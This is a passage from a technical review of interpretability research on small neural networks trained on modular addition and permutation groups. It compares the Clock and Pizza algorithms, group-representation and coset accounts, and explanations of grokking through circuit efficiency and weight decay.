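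The shared embedding has the best experimental support. McCracken and colleagues compared networks with the same number of neurons per layer, step size, weight penalty and share of training data. Adding a trainable embedding to a network with one hidden layer sharply reduced the number of frequencies, but so did adding a second hidden layer while keeping one-hot inputs. The embedding is therefore not the only way to produce the reduction. McCracken and colleagues write that they do not know why the reduction occurs.

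Width alone cannot explain why the networks use so few frequencies. Ding and colleagues' hidden layers of 100 neurons are smaller than the 232 that the margin theorem requires at p = 59, but even 100 neurons would be enough for 12 frequencies at eight neurons each. The networks with 1,024 neurons exceed the theorem's minimum at every modulus tested, and those with an embedding still used few frequencies.

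Ding and colleagues found that fewer frequencies survived as they increased weight decay, so its strength matters within one design. Strong decay is not necessary, however, because McCracken and colleagues used a penalty of only 0.00001. None of these comparisons tests coupled against decoupled weight decay with everything else held fixed. Networks with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer kept every frequency whether they were trained with plain gradient descent, Adam or AdamW, so the optimiser does not seem to be decisive for them.

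A network could also have few frequencies because training stopped before it converged. Training approaches the maximum margin very slowly, because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the gaps grow. Morwani and colleagues doubled the step size ten times, from 0.05 to 51.2, to speed up the final stage. In Kunin and colleagues' experiment, the inputs favoured some frequencies and the network learned the frequencies one at a time, so stopping early would have left some out. But in Ding and colleagues' network, every frequency is present at the start and most then disappear, so longer training would have to bring back frequencies that weight decay had already removed. Continuing such a run with weaker decay would show whether any return.

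An embedding and an extra layer may have the same effect because each makes weight decay penalise splitting amplitude between neurons. In the reparameterised models discussed earlier, weight decay on K factors acts as a penalty on their product raised to the power 2/K. A one-hot ReLU network with one hidden layer has two layers of weights, so the penalty on a frequency is proportional to its amplitude, and splitting the amplitude doesn't change the total penalty. A trainable embedding or a second hidden layer adds a third factor, which makes the penalty proportional to the amplitude to the power 2/3. One strong frequency then has a smaller penalty than several weak ones with the same total amplitude. Ding and colleagues' network has four layers of weights, including the embedding, so its power would be 1/2.

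The table below gives the gap that each set of frequencies would achieve for p = 59 with the same sum of squared weights. The columns use different units, so only values in the same column are comparable.

| Frequencies in use | Two layers of weights | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single one | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.026 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| 1, 4, 16 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
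| 1, 8, 13, 28 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| All 29 | 1.02 | 0.19 | 0.035 |

With two layers, using all 29 frequencies gives by far the largest gap. With three or four layers, a well-chosen set of three or four frequencies does better than the full set, while a single frequency still does poorly. These results are consistent with both sides of the disagreement, and with McCracken and colleagues' observation that single-frequency networks are rare and appear only at the edge of the settings they tried.

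The calculation is a plausibility argument. It assumes that the frequencies have equal amplitudes, that each has its own neurons and embedding directions, and that the layers are balanced. It also requires training to find a well-chosen set of frequencies, but training appears to select them largely by their starting strength.

Depth alone could reduce the number of frequencies. In the three-layer linear example, a feature's initial lead grew even without weight decay. To separate the two explanations, one could train the embedding network with a penalty that does not increase when the weights are split among more frequencies. The $L_{2,3}$ norm has this property for squaring neurons. If ordinary weight decay keeps the number of frequencies small, many more should survive under the new penalty.

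## How much the learned algorithm varies between networks

A network can use a frequency to place the integers on a circle, but it still has to combine two points on that circle into an answer. Zhong and colleagues described two algorithms for this, the Clock and the Pizza. Researchers have since disputed whether trained networks use both, and there is a similar dispute about networks that learn to combine permutations.

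### Clock and Pizza

Both algorithms place a and b on the circle at the angles wa and wb, where w = 2πk/p. They give a candidate answer c the scores

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),\qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The Clock adds the two angles, which requires products of the two inputs' coordinates. The Pizza adds the coordinates themselves, which amounts to finding the midpoint between the two points:

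$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b)=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so each answer has its own pair of opposite slices of the disc. A midpoint's distance from the centre depends on a − b, because two points close together on the circle have a midpoint near the edge, while two nearly opposite points have a midpoint near the centre. To read off the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle and ignore which side of the centre it is on. Absolute values do both, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value.

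In the earlier example with p = 7 and k = 2, four different pairs of numbers add up to 1:

| Pair | Clock score for 1 | Pizza score for 1 | Pizza margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 2 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| 0 + 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| 3 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

With p = 59, the lowest-scoring pairs get less than 3 per cent of the score of the highest-scoring pairs. A network that uses the Pizza algorithm therefore needs several circles, so that pairs with low scores on one circle get higher scores on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network's embedding to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent.

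### Two tests for telling them apart

Gradient symmetry compares how a score responds to small changes in the two embeddings. If the network uses only their sum, changing either embedding has the same effect. In the Clock, the gradient for a depends on b's embedding, and vice versa, so the two gradients generally differ. Zhong and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity between the two gradients over 100 random combinations of a, b and c. An average of 1 means the gradients always point in the same direction.

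Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, as a fraction of how much it varies over all pairs. It is near 0 if the difference determines the score, as in the Pizza, and near 1 if the difference has no influence. The fraction would be undefined for an ideal Clock, which would give every correct answer the same score, so the test depends on the irregularities of real networks.

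Zhong and colleagues first applied the tests to two one-layer transformers, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention weights. Ordinary attention calculates from the inputs how strongly to weight each of them, so its output contains products of the inputs, which the Clock requires. The constant-attention network had a gradient symmetry of 0.99 and a distance irrelevance of 0.17, compared with 0.33 and 0.85 for the network with ordinary attention. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores on each of its three main circles, while the Clock formula explained only about 75 per cent.

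### The effect of attention and width

To move gradually from one design to the other, Zhong and colleagues mixed the learned attention weights M with constant weights J, all equal to 1:

$$M'=\alpha M+(1-\alpha)J .$$

"The Clock and the Pizza" reports experiments on transformers trained to add numbers modulo p = 59, with the attention share α drawn at random between 0 and 1. At a width of 128, networks with a low share learned the Pizza algorithm, and those with a high share learned the Clock. Across widths from 32 to 512, wider networks needed a larger share of attention to learn the Clock. The paper plots the boundary between the two algorithms, which is almost a straight line, but doesn't state a threshold. At a width of 1,024, after several tries, a network with full attention also learned the Pizza, with a gradient symmetry of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156.

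*The Clock and the Pizza* suggests that a wider network has more capable linear layers, while each attention weight remains a single number, so attention contributes relatively less. Near the boundary between the two algorithms, some circles in a network may work as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

For these results, Zhong and colleagues compared only the trained networks whose embeddings form almost perfect circles. These were 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. In other networks, the integers lay along a line or a more complicated curve. The criterion may also exclude some networks that do use circles, because it is based on the principal components (the directions in which the embedding varies most), and these can mix two circles of equal strength.

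### Do trained networks contain a Clock?

In May 2025, Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm. They model a neuron's input, before the ReLU, as a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, both at the same frequency. They prove that such a neuron is active only on runs of neighbouring points on its circle. Different frequencies put the integers in different orders, so combining runs from several frequencies can single out the answer. They compare this to using the Chinese remainder theorem to recover a number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and 13. In their account, networks can still differ in the details, as two programs can carry out the same search with different code.

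*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, December 2025), which shares several authors with the previous paper, makes the stronger claim that the Clock does not arise naturally in these networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues group the neurons that share a frequency and study the shape their inputs form over all 3,481 pairs. If each neuron's two waves have the same phase, the shape is the disc of midpoints that the Pizza uses. If the phases are independent, it is a torus, the surface of a ring, which records both angles separately. The Clock would produce a circle on which position depends only on the sum of the angles.

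They downloaded the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and found the disc in both. Two directions explained over 99 per cent of the variation in the neurons' inputs. According to their appendix, they also trained 703 networks of each of four designs. Two were transformers, one with constant attention and one with learned attention, and two were plain networks, one that adds the embeddings and one that joins them end to end. For each neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most, which shows whether its phases match.

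The statistical distance between the resulting distributions, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.03 for the two kinds of transformer (0.02 in a figure caption). It was 0.17 for the transformer with learned attention and the plain network that joins the embeddings. The holes in the shapes were also counted in a further 100 networks of each design and depth. The transformers and the network that adds embeddings mostly had discs in the first layer, with circles appearing in later layers or in the scores. The network that joins embeddings started with a torus.

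The theorem behind these shapes cannot by itself rule out the Clock, because it assumes that each neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b, whereas the Clock requires a wave in a + b. The evidence against the Clock therefore comes from the measurements, which have exceptions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few neurons in the transformers with learned attention also contain a wave in a + b.

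They repeated both of Zhong and colleagues' tests. For gradient symmetry, they used every combination of a, b and c instead of only 100 of them. Neither test always identified a network's design, but gradient symmetry still separated the two kinds of transformer fairly well. The statistical distance between the two kinds was 0.77 on that test, which they label a "very strong difference", and 0.21 on distance irrelevance. Their 703 networks of each kind are not an exact replication, because they used weaker weight decay than Zhong and colleagues, and different decay for the two kinds.

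The two groups disagree partly about facts. Zhong and colleagues inferred from scores and gradients that learned attention adds the angles, but the inputs to the next layer in their own Clock network form a disc. The unequal gradients do not necessarily contradict this. A gradient measures the effect of moving an embedding away from its learned position, and moving it would also change the attention weights. Fixing the attention weights of a trained Clock network at their average values would show how much the network depends on their products.

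They also disagree about what counts as one algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the disc and the torus as the same solution because the disc is a flattened torus and because every design turns two angles into the angle of the sum. But the second reason applies to any network that solves the task with circles, including a true Clock. If an algorithm is the computation from the representation to the answer, the disc and the torus are still different algorithms, because their intermediate steps differ.

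### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads its inputs one at a time and updates an internal state at each step. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained one on 30 per cent of the pairs for p = 113, giving it a, b and an equals sign in turn. The network used six of the 56 frequencies, and other runs used six to eight. Removing any one frequency left accuracy above 99 per cent, but removing four reduced it to 28 per cent.

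At each frequency, waves in a + b fitted the final state with a relative error of at most 1.7 per cent. Rangamani concludes that the network uses the same method as the Clock. The fit makes a Pizza pattern in the final state unlikely, because the factor that depends on a − b would leave about a fifth of the variation unexplained. But the network updates its state once more after reading b, so it could form the midpoint first and then remove the dependence on a − b. Rangamani did not measure gradient symmetry or distance irrelevance, so it is still unclear how the network computes the sum.

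### Multiplying permutations

Researchers have also trained networks on groups other than modular addition, such as S₅, the group of all 120 ways to reorder five objects. They disagree about whether the networks use group representations, in which each element is represented by a matrix and multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements, or cosets. A coset is the set you get by combining every element of a subgroup (a smaller group inside the group) with one fixed element. For example, in addition modulo 6, the subgroup {0, 3} has the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}.

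Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, propose that a network converts a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives each candidate c the score

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big).$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when c is the correct answer. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the score is twice the Clock's.

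Their main network had 128 neurons. Seven encoded the sign representation, which records only whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps, and 119 encoded the standard representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices. The other two were inactive. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that encodes the product in the standard representation raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

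Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S₅ from different random seeds. Most often, a network learned two group representations, typically the sign and standard representations, but some networks learned more. Three others, one with 4 × 4 matrices and two with 5 × 5, appeared less often, and the one with 6 × 6 matrices never appeared. They also trained plain networks and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds per architecture for each group. All of these networks fitted the proposed algorithm, but they varied in which group representations they learned. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that the networks share a general method but differ in the features they use.

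The order in which networks learned the group representations also varied. They consistently learned the sign representation first, but did not always learn the others in order of size. The main network learned sign after about 250 epochs and the standard representation only after about 50,000. Sign alone leaves 60 possible answers, so it cannot raise accuracy above one in 60.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same network design for S₅ and S₆ but reached a different conclusion. Almost every neuron's input took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. Suppose one permutation moves a chosen object to place i, and the next moves whatever is in place j to a chosen destination. The object reaches the destination only if i = j. In their example, a neuron assigns the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for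 one permutation and the opposite values for the other, so the sum is zero exactly when the places match. A ReLU removes negative sums, so a second neuron with the opposite signs is needed to detect those. Together, the checks for all 25 combinations of object and destination determine the product of the two permutations.

The two accounts overlap. The 25 yes-or-no results are the entries of a 5 × 5 matrix that shows where each object ends up, and such matrices are themselves a group representation, made up of the standard one and a constant part. A neuron input with one value for each of these cosets therefore lies within the standard representation and the constant part. Chughtai and colleagues' finding that the standard representation accounted for 93 per cent of the embeddings is thus consistent with both accounts. The accounts still differ on how the neurons calculate the product, and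 the few distinct values that Stander and colleagues observed support the matching of places over general matrix multiplication.

According to *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026), Wilson Wu and colleagues reconciled the two descriptions in a 2025 paper. McCracken and colleagues propose a different connection. They call their runs of neighbouring points "approximate cosets" because a prime modulus has no subgroups that could provide useful exact cosets. The modulus 66 does have such subgroups, and networks trained with it learned frequencies that correspond to exact cosets more often than other frequencies. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks use exact or approximate cosets for every group, but they tested only modular addition.

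### Starting weights, gradients and weight decay

Ding and colleagues tested how the starting weights affect a network's frequencies by keeping one part of those weights fixed over many runs. Nobody has yet done this for the choice between Clock and Pizza. Finding a Pizza at full attention took "several tries", which suggests that the random start matters, at least for some designs.

For permutations, Jeong and colleagues provide more direct evidence. S₅ has two group representations with 4 × 4 matrices, and either is enough to solve the task. The same one became dominant in all 20 of their runs, regardless of which had the stronger initial signal. They identify it as the one in the coset circuit, which suggests it is the standard representation. At the start of training, each normally accounts for about 13 per cent of the embedding's squared size. When they raised the other representation's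 initial share to 15 per cent, it became dominant in three of ten runs, and at 18 per cent it did so in all ten. The starting weights can therefore determine which representation dominates, but their ordinary random variation was too small to do so.

This differs from modular addition with a prime modulus, where multiplying every number by a constant can turn any frequency into any other without changing the task. Modular addition therefore gives no frequency an advantage, so small differences at the start of training can determine which frequencies the network learns. No relabelling of the permutations exchanges the two group representations in this way, so the permutation task can give one of them an advantage.

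Jeong and colleagues report which of two candidates won, while Chughtai and colleagues count every group representation that contributes to the scores. This difference may partly explain why the first study found a consistent winner and the second found variation. In eight of Jeong and colleagues' 20 runs, the winner made up only 33 to 58 per cent of the final embedding, so other representations could also have contributed. Even so, Chughtai and colleagues sometimes found the alternative with 4 × 4 matrices, which never won in the 20 runs.

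There is little direct evidence about how gradients affect which algorithm a network learns. Zhong and colleagues saw a Pizza-like pattern appear early in the training of a Clock network and then gradually disappear. The loss may initially strengthen the computation that ReLU neurons can do most easily, but Zhong and colleagues did not measure the gradients for the two algorithms separately.

Zhong and colleagues also kept weight decay fixed at 2, so their experiments cannot show whether it affects the choice of algorithm. They suspect weight decay removes extra circles from Pizza networks. These circles have twice the frequency of the main ones, so numbers that are nearly opposite on a main circle are close together on an extra one, which helps with the pairs on which the Pizza is weakest. The extra circles were still visible at the end of training, but the main circles alone gave 99.7 per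 cent accuracy. McCracken and colleagues tried 12 strengths of weight decay, and the neurons in the first layer of their transformers still fitted the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b.

In the permutation networks of Jeong and colleagues, weight decay strongly affected how long generalisation took, while increasing the power of the gradient noise a hundredfold changed the time by only about 10 per cent. But weight decay does not explain why networks usually learn the standard representation. Chughtai and colleagues report that the alternative performs better for the same size of weights, so weight decay should favour the alternative.

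## Memorising the training pairs or learning the rule

Most of the networks compared so far had learned the rule, whichever algorithm they used. During grokking, a network first stores its training pairs and later applies the rule. The weights that store the pairs form a memorising circuit, and those that carry out the rule form a general circuit.

### Three phases in one transformer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) wanted to find out when the general circuit forms, so in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* they first worked out how a finished network calculates its answers. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the table for p = 113, or about 3,830 pairs, using AdamW with a step size of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. It fitted the training pairs early, but test accuracy approached 100 per cent only after about 10,000 epochs. The finished network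 relied on five frequencies. Removing the directions that carry these frequencies from the neurons' activity raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing. Removing all the other frequencies from the scores instead lowered the loss by 70 per cent.

They then used the five frequencies to examine earlier stages of the same run. The restricted loss is the network's loss when its scores keep only a constant and the waves in a + b at these frequencies, so it measures how well the general circuit would do alone. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only these frequencies, so it rises as the network comes to depend on the general circuit. The two measures divide training into three phases:

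| Epochs | Phase | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The general circuit formed over about 8,000 epochs while the training and test losses hardly changed. Test loss fell only during cleanup, presumably because the memorising circuit added wrong scores on unseen pairs until then. The sum of squared weights fell slowly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, and Nanda and colleagues infer that weight decay drives both phases. In their experiments, weaker decay delayed grokking, and networks without decay or some other regularisation did not grok. With enough training pairs, the test loss fell together with the training loss. Chughtai and colleagues found the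 same phases, partly overlapping, in their main permutation network.

Computing either measure requires knowing the final frequencies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on networks' internal workings, describes this as typical, because researchers derive such measures from the finished mechanism and apply them to earlier checkpoints. The measures show that a circuit was forming before accuracy rose, but Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the measures cannot predict when accuracy will rise.

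### Circuit efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes three conditions under which training replaces a circuit that has memorised the training pairs with a general one. The general circuit must work on unseen pairs, while the memorising circuit does not. The general circuit must also be more efficient, meaning that it produces the same scores with smaller weights. Finally, training must strengthen the general circuit more slowly. The memorising circuit then fits the data first, and training can afterwards lower the total of loss and weight penalty by moving weight to the general circuit.

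To check that these conditions are sufficient, Varma and colleagues built a simplified model. Each circuit is a fixed table of scores, and training can change only its strength, $w_G$ for the general circuit and $w_M$ for the memorising one. The correct answer to a training pair scores $w_G+w_M$. On an unseen pair, the correct answer scores $w_G$ and some wrong answer scores $w_M$. With q possible answers, training minimises

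$$\log\!\Big(1+(q-1)\,e^{-(w_G+w_M)}\Big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big(P_G^2\,w_G^{2/\nu}+P_M^2\,w_M^{2/\nu}\Big).$$

Here $P_G$ and $P_M$ are the sizes of the weights each circuit needs to produce a score of 1, so the more efficient circuit has the smaller value. As in the margin theorems, multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the scores by $c^\nu$. A circuit of strength $w$ therefore needs weights of size $Pw^{1/\nu}$.

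Each strength is in turn a product of two factors. One factor starts at 0, and the other starts at 1 for the memorising circuit and at 0.005 for the general one. The gradient on each factor is proportional to the other factor, as in the two-layer linear network, so the memorising circuit at first grows 40,000 times as fast. Varma and colleagues ran the model with $P_M=2$ and ν = 1.2 and changed one condition at a time:

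| General circuit | Result |
|---|---|
| More efficient ($P_G=1$), slow start | It begins to grow noticeably by about step 2,500 and replaces the memorising circuit, and test loss falls late |
| Less efficient ($P_G=4$), slow start | It never grows, and test loss stays high |
| More efficient ($P_G=1$), equal start | Test loss falls together with training loss |

How completely one circuit replaces the other depends on ν. If both circuits give identical scores on the training pairs and ν is below 2, then at the minimum

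$$\frac{w_G}{w_M}=\left(\frac{P_M}{P_G}\right)^{2\nu/(2-\nu)},$$

which is 8 for the run with delayed generalisation. If ν is 2 or more, the more efficient circuit takes over completely, as the feature with the larger gain did in the two-feature example, where ν was 2. The decay coefficient λ appears in neither result. Weight decay has to be present, but its strength does not affect which circuit is stronger at the minimum.

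But training may not reach that minimum. When ν is above 2, weight decay can suppress a more efficient circuit if it starts too weak, as happened in the three-layer linear network.

### Why memorising costs more as the data grow

In this model, the general circuit is more efficient by assumption. Varma and colleagues argue that whether the assumption holds depends on the number of training pairs. If training on one more pair produced a more efficient network, that network would also be the better solution for the original pairs, and training on those alone should already have produced it. On average, then, extra pairs should not raise efficiency. A network that stores pairs needs larger weights for nearly every new pair, while a network that follows the rule already answers the new pair correctly and doesn't need larger weights.

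In transformers like the one Nanda and colleagues had used, they measured separately how large the weights must be to memorise the pairs and to apply the rule. To get networks that only memorise, they trained on random labels, which follow no rule. To get networks that learn the rule, they trained on many correct pairs and checked that waves in a + b − c made up more than 95 per cent of the scores. As the number of pairs rose, the memorising networks needed larger weights to give the correct answer the same score, but the networks that had learned the rule did not.

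Efficiency also varied considerably with the random seed, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than the general ones. Varma and colleagues suspect that some sets of frequencies are more efficient than others. The gaps calculated earlier for p = 59 support this, since frequencies 1, 4 and 16 gave a gap 14 times as large as frequencies 1, 2 and 3 at the same amplitude. If the starting weights select the frequencies, they also influence how well the general circuit can compete with memorising.

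Because $P_M$ rises with D and $P_G$ does not, the two should be equal at some number of pairs, which Varma and colleagues call the critical data size:

$$P_M(D_{\text{crit}})=P_G .$$

Above it, the general circuit is more efficient, and below it, memorising is. Varma and colleagues do not give a formula for the critical size, but we can calculate it for the squaring neurons that Morwani and colleagues analysed. The memorising network described earlier uses two neurons for each stored pair. Under the $L_{2,3}$ norm, its cost is proportional to D, and with weights of total size 1 its gap is $2/(3\sqrt3\,D)$. The network that uses every frequency has the gap $\sqrt{2/27}\,/(\sqrt p\,(p-1))$ on every pair, however many of them are in the training set. The two gaps are equal when

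$$D_{\text{crit}}=\sqrt{2p}\,(p-1).$$

This gives 630 pairs for p = 59, or 18 per cent of the table, and 1,684 for p = 113, or 13 per cent. The estimate for p = 113 is close to the sizes at which Varma and colleagues saw mixed behaviour in their transformers. Part of that agreement must be luck, because the transformers have a different architecture and weight penalty, and a more efficient way of memorising would raise the estimate.

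### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Varma and colleagues used the critical size to predict two effects that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. In the first, ungrokking, a network that has learned the rule continues training on fewer pairs than the critical size. Memorising then becomes more efficient than applying the rule, so the network should lose the rule even though every remaining pair still obeys it. Ordinary catastrophic forgetting, by contrast, usually involves training on new examples.

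They trained transformers on the complete table for p = 113, then continued training on subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs, with ten seeds for each of seven sizes. Training accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. Final test accuracy stayed high for subsets above a certain range of sizes and fell almost to zero for those below it. This drop occurred at nearly the same subset size for all the strengths of weight decay they tried, as the theory predicts. Nine other tasks, including other modular operations and permutations, also showed ungrokking, and in most of them the strength of decay didn't affect where it happened either.

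The second effect, semi-grokking, is a late rise to middling test accuracy when the two circuits are about equally efficient. It is harder to produce, because training takes far longer on small data sets and the critical size varies with the seed. Varma and colleagues ran ten seeds at each of 20 sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six of the 200 runs clearly ended in semi-grokking, one of them with a test accuracy of 83 per cent. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy only temporarily. In one run with 1,532 pairs, test accuracy reached about 55 per cent after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Then the size of the weights dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 100 per cent. Varma and colleagues speculate that training had found a more efficient general circuit, perhaps one that takes longer to learn.

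The number of training pairs a network needed depended on its starting weights. Networks that started from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach a test accuracy of 70 per cent, whereas networks that already knew the rule kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. On the small subsets, the networks that had known the rule also ended with a lower training loss, so training from random weights had not found the best available solution. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size an oversimplified concept. A trap like the one in the three-layer linear network could produce this difference, because a general circuit that is already strong can persist in conditions where a weak one could not grow.

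The mixtures are also hard to explain. A transformer's scores pass through more than two layers of weights, so ν is probably above 2, and the theorem would predict one circuit or the other. But the theorem assumes that both circuits give the same scores on every training pair. A network that stores only some of the pairs would violate this assumption and might end up with a mixture.

### Whether the two circuits are separate

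Varma and colleagues treat the circuits as separate parts, each with its own weights. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found evidence for such a division in a different task, sparse parity. The input is a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them, whose positions the network must learn. The researchers trained a network of 1,000 ReLU neurons on 1,000 examples with a weight decay of 0.01. To identify the neurons in use, they removed those with the smallest incoming weights and recorded the smallest number that could remain without changing the network's predictions.

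Before generalisation, the predictions depended on many neurons. Afterwards, six were enough in three of the five runs and eight in the other two. The weights of these few neurons grew rapidly shortly before test accuracy rose, while those of most other neurons shrank towards zero. Until then, the few had been no larger on average than a random set of neurons, so their overall starting size does not appear to have determined which neurons grew. Weight decay did not reduce the circuit to the fewest neurons possible, since a hand-built network can solve the task with four.

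The early, dense network did more than store examples. When Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer on modular addition, its test accuracy before grokking matched the share of unseen pairs whose reverse was in the training set. The network had apparently learned that a + b equals b + a. For division, where order matters, test accuracy before grokking was close to zero.

He and colleagues used a network that treats both orders of a pair alike by design, because it adds the two embeddings. They trained it on 75 per cent of the table for p = 23 with a weight decay of 2.0. With that split, about 72 per cent of the unseen pairs have their reversed version in the training set, so only the rest test whether the network has learned the rule. The network first fitted the pairs that appeared in the training set in both orders. Accuracy on pairs that appeared in only one order initially fell to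 zero, and the network fitted them later.

All the frequencies in each neuron grew during this memorising phase. In the next phase, weight decay removed the weaker frequencies while the leading frequency and the weight norm kept growing, and the test loss dropped sharply. Near step 10,000, weight decay became the dominant influence and slowly raised test accuracy towards 100 per cent.

In this network, the winning frequency was already part of the memorising solution, so the idea of two separate circuits fits it less well than it fits the parity network. A network can also retain both the memorised pairs and the rule. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Doshi and colleagues found both in two-layer networks trained on slightly corrupted data. They reduced the memorising by pruning the relevant neurons or adding regularisation.

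### Why the second phase is slow

Circuit efficiency explains why the general circuit should eventually win, but not how long that takes. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, derive a time scale for gradient flow as the decay λ becomes very small. The weights first move almost as they would without decay and reach a point where the loss gradient is zero. In a network with more weights than it needs, such points form a continuous surface. Decay then moves the weights along this surface towards a smaller norm, which takes a time of order 1/λ. With time measured as τ = λt, the slow motion follows

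$$\frac{dw}{d\tau}=-\Pi_w\,w .$$

The projection $\Pi_w$ keeps only the part of the vector that lies along the surface, because the loss gradient cancels the rest. In the two-weight example, the surface is the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, and the weights drift slowly along it from (3, 1) to (1, 2). On a curved surface, the drift may end at a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest norm but does not have the smallest norm.

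Boursier and colleagues showed both phases by training a model to fill in half the entries of a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3, with λ = 0.001. The model fitted the visible entries by about time 1, but its matrix had too many large singular values. From about time 100, all but three of these shrank, and by time 10,000 the model had recovered the true matrix. The training loss was close to zero for nearly all of this time.

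The theorem requires a smooth loss and weights that stay bounded when the network is trained without weight decay. The first condition excludes ReLU networks, although a small ReLU network behaved the same way in the paper's experiments. The second excludes cross-entropy once a network has fitted every pair, because the loss then keeps falling as the weights grow. The theorem therefore does not cover the modular-addition experiments described here. As a rough comparison, 1/λ corresponds to 1,000 epochs at the step size and weight decay that Nanda and colleagues used, and their circuit took about 8,000 epochs to form.

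Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, explains how weight decay can help the hidden layer learn new features in the slow phase. In a two-layer network trained on the squared error, the output layer can fit the training pairs using the random features of the hidden layer, which barely changes at first. If it fits them perfectly, no error remains to train the hidden layer. Decay prevents a perfect fit. When the output layer has settled, the gradient that reaches the hidden neurons' activity is approximately

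$$G\approx\frac{\lambda}{(Kc_1+\lambda)(nc_2+\lambda)}\;YY^{\top}F ,$$

where F is the activity of K neurons on n training pairs, Y contains the correct answers, both with their averages subtracted, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The product $YY^{\top}F$ adds up a neuron's activity over pairs with the same answer, so the gradient strengthens features that those pairs share. For small λ it is proportional to λ, like the remaining error in the two-feature example.

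Tian trained 2,048 neurons on 40 per cent of the table for p = 71, with 15 seeds. With a weight decay of 0.0002, the output weights changed first, then the hidden weights, and the networks grokked. The networks trained without decay did not grok. If the output weights start small, the same useful term also appears briefly at the start of training, whatever the decay. Weight decay therefore maintains this term, which would otherwise fade as the output layer fits the data.

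Tian also proves that, for squaring neurons with fixed-length weight vectors and an odd modulus, this gradient has stable end points only at single frequencies, and that every frequency is equally good. The gradient can therefore lead neurons to learn waves rather than other patterns, but which wave a neuron learns must depend on its starting weights.

### Whether a smaller norm causes generalisation

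Smaller weights might accompany generalisation without causing it. Nanda and colleagues and Tian both found no grokking when they removed weight decay, but this shows only that decay matters in their networks. Decay also changes the gradients, and Tian's explanation would hold even if the norm had no effect on test accuracy. Boursier and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not by itself imply a lower test loss. Some other networks grok without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues call the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest that the implicit bias of gradient descent also favours the general circuit in those cases.

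The timing is not consistent either. In one run by Varma and colleagues, the norm peaked at about step 200, but the test loss did not start to fall until about step 3,500. In the run by He and colleagues, the test loss dropped while the norm was still rising. The norm also leaves much of the solution undetermined, since Sager and colleagues could change how many neurons a network used while its norm stayed within a few per cent.

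These observations are evidence against the simple claim that networks generalise when their total norm falls. They are weaker evidence against circuit efficiency, which concerns how large the weights must be to produce a given score. A network whose weights are growing can become more efficient if its scores grow fast enough, and a general circuit that is already forming may not affect test accuracy until it outweighs the memorised answers. The comparison of memorising and general networks at equal scores is therefore more relevant to circuit efficiency than the norm of a single run, though it does not show what made any one network change.

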